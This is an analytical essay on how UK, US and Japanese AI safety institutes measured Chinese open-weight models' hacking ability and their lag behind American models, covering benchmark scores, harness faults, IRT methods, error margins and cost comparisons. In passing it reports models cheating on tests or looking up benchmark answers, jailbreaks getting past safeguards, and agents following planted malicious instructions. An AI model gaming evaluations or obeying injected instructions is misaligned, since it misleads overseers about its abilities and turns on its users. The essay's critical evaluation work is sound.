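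Ten attempts are too few to show which of the two American models is better, since six and seven successes are practically the same result. They are also too few to show that Kimi K3 succeeds "10 percent of the time". An attacker would need about 56 attempts per success if its true success rate were at the bottom of the confidence interval, and two or three if it were at the top.

That uncertainty makes little difference to a minister deciding whether to warn companies. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. If Kimi K3 cost the same, a successful attack on such a network would cost between $115 and $2,600. A criminal gang could afford either amount, so the case for a warning is about equally strong at both ends of the interval. The width of the interval would matter much more to an official forecasting the number of attacks.

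A hundred attempts would have cost only about $4,600 at the same price per attempt, and ten successes among them would have narrowed the interval to between 6 and 17 percent. The obstacle was more likely hosting or time than money. The institutes have less excuse for reporting the average steps reached, 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2, without a margin of error. UK AISI had shown the range across attempts in its July study, and adding it here would have taken minutes.

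### The write-up and the August update

A program scores ExploitBench quickly by running the exploit that the model submits, but finding out how the model got its result takes longer because somebody has to read the logs. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page explains that the company limited which websites its next model, GLM-5.3, could reach during the benchmark to stop it from cheating. The precaution was sensible, since *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular caught the model cheating in separate tests. Testers in a hurry may count an answer obtained by cheating as a success. UK AISI and CAISI did not describe any review of Kimi K3's logs.

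In their write-up, the institutes were candid about its main limits. They put "preliminary" in the title and covered the hosting problem, the single benchmark and the missing defenders. But the write-up has less of the detail needed to repeat the tests than CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2, which lists the chips, model compression, settings and token budgets. For Kimi K3, the institutes mostly referred readers to earlier reports and did not say how many times they ran each ExploitBench task.

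NIST updated the assessment on 12 August, according to its website, but did not list the changes. The update did not add the wider tests that UK AISI had planned. The updated text still describes the publication of the weights as a future event, and the estimate of overall hacking ability is still based on 41 tasks. NIST had also edited the UK AISI and CAISI page about five and a half hours after it went up, again without saying why.

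If Moonshot kept to its schedule, the weights had been available to the testers for 16 days by then. CAISI took 22 days to complete its report on GLM-5.2, so the lack of a fuller report in mid-August is not surprising. But anybody who quoted a number in July needs to know whether it is still there, and the July deadline is no reason to leave out a list of changes in August.

### GLM-5.3 at two speeds

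Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed the release of its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 34 days after the announcement, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own on 30 October, after 77 days. Both used ExploitBench, so we can compare them to see what the extra time added.

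*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The Japanese testers reached a similar view, but only on their second try. In their first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

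The testers looked through the logs to find out why. On 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never called the scoring tool, so even a working exploit would have received no credit. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 percent of exchanges. The testers then changed three settings in the harness, the software that passes tasks and results to the model. All three affected how the harness handled the model's reasoning, including whether it sent the model's earlier reasoning back at each turn.

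After the change, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 points. It gained at least control of the program's execution on eight tasks, and arbitrary code execution on seven of those. GLM-5.2 rose to only 3.37 points and still didn't reach that level on any task. The testers changed all three settings at once, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed.

A team whose deadline forced it to report after the first run would have told officials that the new model was much worse at hacking than the old one, when it was more than twice as good. A margin of error would not have helped, because it measures random variation, not faults in the test setup.

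Yet a team with a week could have made the repair. It could have noticed that a newer model had scored far below its predecessor, checked the logs and run the tasks again. By the institute's records, the 41 tasks took GLM-5.3 about 74 hours in total, or three days if the testers ran them one after another, and would have cost an estimated $679. But the team would have needed to keep a few days free for this, which is hard to do when an official wants an answer.

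There is also some reason to think nothing so drastic happened with Kimi K3. It scored higher than GLM-5.2 on both tests and completed the simulated network once, so the harness must have been working at least roughly, though a smaller fault could still have lowered its score.

The Japanese testers' slower report did not find greater hacking ability. The model scored 8.34 points, compared with about 9.8 in CAISI's test, which gave it three attempts at each task and kept the best result. But the Japanese testers showed how strongly a score can depend on the harness, and they explained how a company might use the results to decide which software flaws to fix first, although they had not tested whether this method works. They also warned that the model might have seen these known flaws during training, and that taking over V8 alone does not get an attacker past the browser's other protections.

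Working slowly also had a drawback. On 2 October, the Japanese institute reported that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It based this on GLM-5.2. By then, GLM-5.3 had been out for seven weeks, and CAISI's assessment of it had been out for two. A Japanese official who relied on the institute's report in early October would have had an outdated picture, even if every number in it was right.

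Private testers also examined GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Irregular had the model try 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These results came out on 29 September and 29 October. They add to the ExploitBench scores because they cover things ExploitBench would not have measured even with a longer deadline.

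### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores

In their July assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported a score of 24 percent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. CAISI's own report, dated 8 July, gave the model 21.4 percent on the same 41 tasks. Neither institute has published a reason for the difference, but the other published scores give some indication of the cause.

| Tester | How the tester combined the runs | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
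|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Everything the model achieved in any of three runs | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Not stated | 24% | Not tested |
| CAISI's own reports | Not stated for GLM-5.2; best of three for GLM-5.3 | 21.4% | About 61% |
| Japan's institute, first setup | One run | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected setup | One run | 21.0% | 52.1% |

KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives Z.ai's figures. Z.ai counts everything a model managed in any of three runs, so its score can never be lower than the average of the three. Its 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 is close to the joint assessment's 24, while the Japanese score from a single run is close to CAISI's 21.4. So CAISI may have averaged its runs in early July, and the two institutes may have counted the best results two weeks later.

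CAISI's standard error supports the first half of this guess. The benchmark has 16 possible achievements for each task, so three runs of 41 tasks give 1,968 yes-or-no results. If these were all independent, the standard error of a 21.4 percent score would be √(0.214 × 0.786/1,968), or 0.9 points. CAISI published the same figure, and this calculation also gives its published standard errors for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

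If CAISI did calculate its standard errors this way, they are too small. The achievements are stages of one attack, so a model that reaches a late stage has usually passed the earlier ones, and the 16 results for a task are not independent. If the results within each task were perfectly correlated, there would be only 41 independent results and the standard error would be 6.4 points. The correct figure is between 0.9 and 6.4. This possible problem is in the slower and longer of CAISI's two July reports.

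The ranking of Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 still holds, because the joint assessment presumably scored both models the same way. Comparisons across reports are less reliable. The Japanese institute measured Opus 4.8 at 32.6 percent, about the same as Kimi K3's 32 percent, but CAISI measured Opus 4.8 at 38.1 percent. A reader who doesn't know how each tester combined the runs could conclude either that the two models are about equal or that Opus 4.8 scores higher.

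### Access before release

Kimi K3 was already in use when the testers began, but pre-deployment testing has to end by the developer's release date. Based on UK AISI's early timings, one week is enough for the automated tests if nothing goes wrong, but not for manual work or uplift studies.

The British and American institutes faced this problem in their first joint tests. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. They published the results in November and December, after each model was public. They called the findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. The institutes were therefore already giving the caveat found in the Kimi K3 assessment before the pressures of 2026.

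Earlier access is not always better, because a developer may keep training the model while outsiders test it. ARY News reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in May completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. If testers had concluded from an earlier version that Mythos Preview couldn't complete this network, their conclusion would have been out of date within about a month. A long testing window therefore helps most if the developer gives testers the final version with enough time left to repeat the main tests.

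The testing deadline matters more for open-weight models. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it, but UK AISI points out that these options disappear permanently once people have downloaded a model's weights. Moonshot announced its model 11 days before it planned to publish the weights, and Z.ai announced its model two weeks before. UK AISI's automated tests take about that long, and testers could plan for such a delay. A public assessment of Moonshot's model came out during the planned delay, but CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after the planned delay ended.

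### The case for preliminary reports

If UK AISI and CAISI had waited until they could test Kimi K3 properly, as a critic could say they should have, their assessment might have been out of date when it appeared. This happened with CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. NIST published it on 17 July, 31 days after the model's release and one day after Kimi K3's. (The report is dated 8 July but contains a share valuation from 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day.) It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, but that finding was already out of date. If Kimi K3 had taken equally long, the assessment would have appeared on 16 August, two days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

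The size of the difference testers have to detect also matters. A rapid test can be good enough for a coarse claim, and UK AISI and CAISI mostly made coarse claims. Their main conclusion was that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models. On the hardest part of ExploitBench the scores were 0 and 20 out of 41, and a few more weeks of testing would have been unlikely to reverse that. The same evidence would be much too thin to show that Kimi K3 was slightly behind, or that it was safe.

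A stronger objection is that a minister's office may remember "significantly below" and forget "preliminary", especially if no final report ever replaces the first one. The comparison with American models is also easy to misread, because the testers had those models with their outer safeguards switched off, whereas the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 could therefore be well behind in ability and still be more useful to a criminal.

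The reassurance also did not last long. UK AISI had cautioned in its July study that its results could not predict whether later open-weight models would match the recent jump in American ones. GLM-5.3 arrived 22 days after the Kimi K3 assessment. In CAISI's test it scored about 61 percent on ExploitBench, against 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed Anthropic in April. GLM-5.3's score is the best of three attempts and Mythos Preview's probably isn't, so an equal comparison would probably narrow the gap and might put Mythos Preview ahead. But an official who had read in July that open-weight models were far behind needed to know by September that this might no longer be true.

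## How test scores become a headline for officials

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. A week later, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation which found that V4's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months", where the frontier means the best American models. An official can easily remember that finding and repeat it in a meeting. Journalists can also turn it into a stronger claim, as The Decoder did with the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

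The sentence is based on results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI used those results to give each model a single ability score, then got the eight-month figure by looking for the date when an American model had reached V4's score. Both steps involve choices that can change the figure by several months.

### From solved tasks to an ability score

Models of different ages had been tested on different benchmarks, and 60 percent on a hard benchmark may be more impressive than 90 percent on an easy one, so CAISI could not simply average the percentages. It used a method based on item response theory (IRT), which comes from the study of human exams and places each student's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. CAISI treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

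A model's chance of solving a task then depends only on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so

P = 1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

where P is the probability of success, a is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. (CAISI's appendix uses powers of e instead of powers of ten, and multiplying its values by about 174 gives the points on the chart. It calls the points "Elo", after the chess ratings that use the same formula.)

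Suppose an older model has a 50 percent chance of solving some task, so its ability a equals the task's difficulty b. A newer model is 200 points more able. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, so the newer model's chance is 1/1.316, or about 76 percent. The same lead would raise a 10 percent chance to 26 percent, but a 95 percent chance only to 98 percent. Testers therefore learn little about which model is better from a benchmark that every good model gets almost entirely right.

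CAISI's software calculates the scores by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. A 2024 model that never took a 2026 benchmark can still be placed on the scale if enough other models took both old and new tests. CAISI weighted five domains equally (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain.

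V4 scored 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. The gap looks smaller in the benchmark averages. On CAISI's hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent and V4 32 percent, about a fivefold difference in odds. The figures are compatible because an average also includes tasks that both models always solve and tasks that neither can.

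CAISI chose the simplest version of IRT, which it says also predicts results well. This version assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, and that a single ability explains success on all of them. A model trained on some of the questions violates both assumptions. It will solve hard tasks it memorized and fail easier ones it didn't, and the software will still give it a single score.

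### From an ability score to months

CAISI plotted ability against release date, so V4's lag is the horizontal distance back to an American model at the same height. That model is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, about eight and a half months before V4.

CAISI also drew a straight trend line through each country's frontier models, which its later report on GLM-5.2 defines as models more capable than any earlier one from the same country. The horizontal distance between the two lines gives another estimate of the lag, which for V4 was also roughly eight months.

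The margin of error on V4's score is plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, American models gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or about 33 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is less than a month of progress. But if a poor choice of benchmarks made V4's score 100 points too low, the estimated lag would be about three months too long. CAISI's interval doesn't cover that error, and CAISI gave no range for its eight-month estimate.

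The trend lines are also reliable only if progress is fairly steady, and it was not. Between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, released eleven weeks apart, the American frontier rose by 261 points, about three times the earlier pace. Dividing V4's 460-point deficit by the earlier pace gives a lag of about 14 months, while the later pace gives four and a half. Matching V4 to an actual model avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer that method.

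A release date also only approximates the date when a company had the ability. V4's chart covers publicly released models, but a company may hold back its best model for months. If American companies do this more than Chinese ones, the real gap is larger than the chart shows.

The lag also describes the past. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the AI benchmark WeirdML, separates the question of how old the American models are that today's Chinese models match from the question of how long Chinese models will take to match today's American ones. Only the first can be answered on the day of release. Somebody who protects a hospital's computers cares more about the second, and for V4's rivals the first evidence on that question came in August with GLM-5.3.

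### DeepSeek in September 2025

NIST announced CAISI's first large comparison on 30 September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. The comparison did not express the American lead in months.

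The security results were worse for DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, its most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by attackers to divert them from the user's task.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the results as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is roughly right for hacking but wrong for general knowledge. CAISI reprinted the scores in December 2025, when it evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Claude Opus 4 led V3.1 by about one point, 90.2 percent to 89.0.

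CAISI used public benchmarks along with private ones that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. One reason for private tests is that models can look up the answers to public ones. NIST reports that on Cybench, CAISI's testers caught GPT-5 finding the answer on the internet three times and OpenAI's o3 once, but caught no DeepSeek model doing this. Public tasks can therefore inflate an American model's score as well as a Chinese model's, though three cases are far too few to explain GPT-5's lead.

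### DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026

The evaluation of V4 took a week, like the assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but CAISI had V4's weights from the start and ran nine benchmarks on servers it rented. It also took several steps that a testing body under pressure might have skipped.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. Two of the nine were held-out tests, whose tasks developers should not have been able to train on. One was PortBench, CAISI's own benchmark, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI gave 95 percent intervals for the ability scores. To check its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It gave all models the same token budgets and basic agent software.

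CAISI took one visible shortcut when it ran V4 on only part of its set of 285 hacking exercises and used IRT to estimate the score on the whole set, 32 percent. It marked the number as an estimate. In July it repeated the figure in its GLM-5.2 report, still as an estimate and without the margin of error it gave for the other models. Nobody seems to have run the remaining exercises in the two months between the reports.

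CAISI and DeepSeek differed by two to five months on how far V4 trailed the best models. CAISI put the gap at eight months, while DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), that V4 was behind "by approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI's report makes the disagreement look larger because it compares its finding with DeepSeek's benchmark results. By those results, CAISI wrote, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

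### GLM-5.2 and its two lags

CAISI evaluated Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2, by fitting one IRT model to all the benchmarks and another to the hacking benchmarks alone. GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on hacking. This is a lag of about six months overall and a little over four months on hacking.

The right figure for a briefing depends on the decision. An official who wants to know how soon criminals will have stronger tools should use the four-month figure, since GLM-5.2's mathematics scores don't help anyone break into a network. The six-month figure would lead that official to expect too much time. The difference also shows that treating a model's ability as a single quantity is only an approximation, because a model can be closer to the frontier in one domain than in the rest.

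CAISI improved on the V4 report by naming the matching models in its summary and keeping a number of months out of the headline. A reader can see both matches at once, work out the gap in months and ask whether the named model is a fair comparison. CAISI also published standard errors for nearly all the scores and drew a confidence band around each trend line. Any straight trend that leaves the band at some point can be rejected at the 95 percent level.

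The company's claims were again too high. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's PortBench tests, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent, a gap of about three standard errors. GLM-5.2 also scored significantly below even Opus 4.6.

CAISI changed its tests between evaluating V4, which it placed eight months behind American models, and GLM-5.2, which it placed six months behind less than eight weeks later, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The July report omits ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest benchmarks, and adds ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 is probably the better model, but some of Chinese developers' apparent two-month gain may come from the change in tests.

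### The British estimate for hacking

In the same month, UK AISI's headline estimate was that open-weight models trailed closed ones on hacking by 4 to 7 months. The two ends of that range come from different tests, so it is not a margin of error. On the institute's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. On "The Last Ones", the simulated network that Kimi K3 was later tested on, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

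The headline also covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it fits that model less well. V4 was about five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, its lag must have been at least seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

The British short tasks and CAISI's hacking benchmarks both match GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. Because the two institutes got this result with different tasks, the figure of about four months is the best supported of all these estimates.

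UK AISI also concluded that the gap had narrowed from its earlier range of 6 to 10 months, which held through most of 2025. It compared old and new models on the same 70 tasks. It then repeated the recent comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 20 times the token limit, and the same models matched. This was a careful check of the recent figure, but the 2025 figure comes from unpublished internal tests, so outsiders can't verify how much the gap narrowed.

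Unlike CAISI, UK AISI described the months-long gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

### The three benchmarks behind the eight months

Brand and Lambert (2026) made the most specific criticism of the V4 report in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models. They argue that three benchmarks explain V4's large deficit. Readers can easily check this against CAISI's scores, given in percent.

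| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
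| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On the last six benchmarks, V4 averages 88 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 87. If CAISI had used only those, V4 would have matched a model less than three months old. On the first three, V4 averages 41 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 56. These three make up half the total when each domain has equal weight, because ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning in the table and the hacking exercises are the only test of hacking.

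Brand and Lambert are right about the arithmetic, but that doesn't mean the eight-month figure is wrong. On four of the other six benchmarks, every score in the table is 90 percent or higher, so those tests can't show much of a gap even if there is one. The three hard benchmarks may dominate the result because they still separate good models from very good ones.

They also object that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, a difference CAISI disclosed. According to a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?*, the official scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points higher than CAISI's. CAISI's scoring therefore lowered the American results too, so it probably explains little of V4's deficit.

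CAISI's main answer to the charge of selective testing is that it chose its benchmarks beforehand, but it published no dated list, so outsiders can't verify this. None of the three decisive benchmarks appeared in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking five months earlier. There were good reasons to replace old tests. For example, models looked up the answers to Cybench, and nearly all of them scored about 90 percent on MMLU-Pro. Still, CAISI could easily have published a dated list, which would have settled the matter.

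### Private tests and simple tools

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, attacks the 2025 report for its private tests. He calls them "secret benchmarks" that nobody can reproduce or verify, and concludes that the report is advocacy.

CAISI keeps tasks secret to avoid contamination. Once tasks are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. The evidence for this is fairly good. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks by recording when each group first reached a given score. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, probably because their developers, on purpose or not, train more closely to the public tests.

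Private tests can be biased in favor of closed models, though. Testing a closed model, unlike an open-weight one, requires sending the tasks to its developer's servers, where they could leak into later training. *How far behind are open models?* cites ARC-AGI-2 as a test where such leaks could help closed models and make the gap between open and closed models look too large. Testers who use outside companies to host open models may also get a slightly faulty version, which would exaggerate the gap too. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting V4 itself.

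Hartford's point about verification is still fair. CAISI could address it without publishing any tasks by letting another institute run PortBench on the same models and report the scores. Publishing more about its methods would also help, though less. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its IRT method "in the near future". The GLM-5.2 report added some detail on the trend lines, but in early December NIST listed neither document among the centre's news.

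Brand and Lambert's other complaint concerns elicitation. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software, while programmers use richer tools such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work with them. CAISI's stated reason is comparability, since a tester who gave each model different software could not tell how much of the score came from the model. Identical software suits a comparison between models, but an official who needs to know what an attacker could do with V4 would want each model tested with the best tools available. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does, though both think the benchmarks are imperfect.

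### Why public leaderboards show a smaller gap

Brand and Lambert cite the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that also combines many benchmarks with IRT. They read it as showing a gap of 3 to 7 months since January 2025. Epoch AI itself estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026.

That number depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag on the same data rose from four months to six. Epoch AI also warns that its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't release all their best models.

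CAISI compares countries, while this index figure compares open models with closed ones, but *How far behind are open models?* got nearly the same results when it counted only Chinese open models. In a separate analysis by country, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
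|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's paper, quoted by CFR | V4 Pro and the best models | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI, May | V4 Pro and American models, nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and American models, all domains | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4 (short tasks) to 7 (simulated network) |
| Epoch AI, January to May | Open and closed models | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
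| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

CAISI's figure of eight months is toward the high end, but about what you would expect from a set of tests in which held-out tasks count heavily. "About 5 to 9 months, depending on the tests" would have been a duller headline but a better summary of what anyone knew in May.

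The direction of change is even less certain than the size of the gap. The trend lines in CAISI's V4 chart move apart, which prompted the talk of China falling behind. In August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported on a Bloomberg analysis that found the American lead narrowing. New models had come out in the meantime, and the two analyses used different tests, so the headlines don't necessarily contradict each other. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, adds that the important tasks change every 12 to 18 months. Chinese companies may catch up on coding just as American ones move on to law or accounting, and a single figure for the gap doesn't show this.

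### The cost comparison

Officials also care about price, because low prices help models spread. CAISI's cost findings are weaker than its capability findings, and each relies on a single American model.

NIST's 2025 announcement said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. The evidence was that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 percent less on average to reach a similar level on 13 benchmarks. Hartford complains that NIST alleged a higher price per token, but the claim was about the cost of getting the same results. That measure is more useful because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them.

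To compare V4's cost with that of American models, CAISI excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, which had an ability score of 749 to V4's 800. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI left out PortBench because the cost method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of a technical fault in the GPT-5.4 mini run.

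CAISI aimed to compare models of similar ability and price, which is reasonable for a buyer who has already narrowed the choice to cheap models. But the price filter excludes the American models over which V4's advantage is likely to be greatest. It also excludes models with expensive tokens that could still be cheaper overall because they need few of them. The cost comparison also omits GPT-5, the model on which the eight-month lag is based, even though a reader who has just learned that V4 performs like GPT-5 would want to know which costs less.

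UK AISI's figures show how much the choice of reference model can matter. The institute compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which did about equally well on the short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, so V4 was about 45 times cheaper. The tasks and perhaps the prices differed from CAISI's, but a gap that large comes mostly from comparing V4 with an expensive model rather than a cheap one. An official who read only CAISI's evaluation would think V4's price advantage was modest.

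### Who chose the question

Hartford also criticizes the 2025 report as industrial policy presented as security research, noting that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan commissioned it.

He is right about the commission. According to NIST's announcement, the plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models and to assess the state of international AI competition, along with "malign foreign influence". This is why the 2025 report counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American reference models. Hartford objects that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. More tasks or better error bars would not address his objection, because even an accurate count of Chinese narratives would leave American bias unmeasured.

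An evaluator can be biased in choosing its questions and still measure the answers fairly, and CAISI's later results suggest that its measurements were mostly unbiased. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek was more expensive than a comparable American model, and in 2026 that it was cheaper. It described GLM-5.2 as probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release. It did not repeat the test of party narratives in its V4 or GLM-5.2 evaluation. A body that adjusted its numbers to please a commerce secretary would probably not have reported these results.

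The question officials ask still affects what they learn. If they ask how far behind China is, they get an average over five domains, in which olympiad mathematics counts as much as hacking. If they want to know how long defenders have to prepare, they get the hacking figure alone. For GLM-5.2 that figure was two months shorter than the average, and CAISI could give it only because its testers had fitted the hacking results separately.

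## What the bodies add to evaluation science

CAISI borrowed the method behind its headline figures from research on exams, but both CAISI and UK AISI also develop their own testing methods. If serving policymakers and advancing evaluation science support each other, this research should start with problems from real assessments, and later assessments should use the results. The research often does start that way, but later assessments use the results less consistently, especially at CAISI, which published a careful paper on margins of error in February 2026 and still seems to have miscalculated some of its own in July.

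### Two meanings of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the share of a benchmark's questions that a model gets right, from generalized accuracy, the share it would get right across all questions of that kind. If a model gets 70 percent of the benchmark's questions right, that figure is its benchmark accuracy and an estimate of its generalized accuracy. Officials nearly always need generalized accuracy, because real attackers would use a model for tasks other than CAISI's 285 hacking exercises.

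Generalized accuracy is less certain because the questions are only a sample, and another equally good set might have been easier or harder. Suppose testers put n questions to a model and ask each one k times. Let W be the variance in the model's results from run to run on the same question, and B the variance in its success rate from question to question. In the simplest case, the standard errors are

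benchmark accuracy: √(W/(nk))

generalized accuracy: √(B/n + W/(nk)).

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions ten times each and scores 70 percent. For right-or-wrong answers, the variance between questions (B) and the variance across runs of the same question (W) add up to 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If the model is fairly consistent, B might be 0.16 and W 0.05. The standard error is then 0.7 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.1 points for generalized accuracy. More runs could shrink the error for benchmark accuracy almost to zero, but the error for generalized accuracy would not fall below 4 points without more questions.

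Many testers average the scores and divide their standard deviation by √n to get a margin of error. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, this margin is valid for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide for benchmark accuracy. Because a narrower margin is enough for benchmark accuracy, one model can be significantly better than another on a benchmark without being significantly better on the wider set of questions.

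Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which statisticians in other fields have long used. It has almost the same form as CAISI's IRT model, but it treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions. Testers can then estimate how widely difficulty varies in that population and draw some conclusions about questions nobody has written yet.

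The researchers tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar scores, but the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals are narrower because it makes more assumptions, and they are wrong if those assumptions are wrong. Testers can check some of the assumptions against the data.

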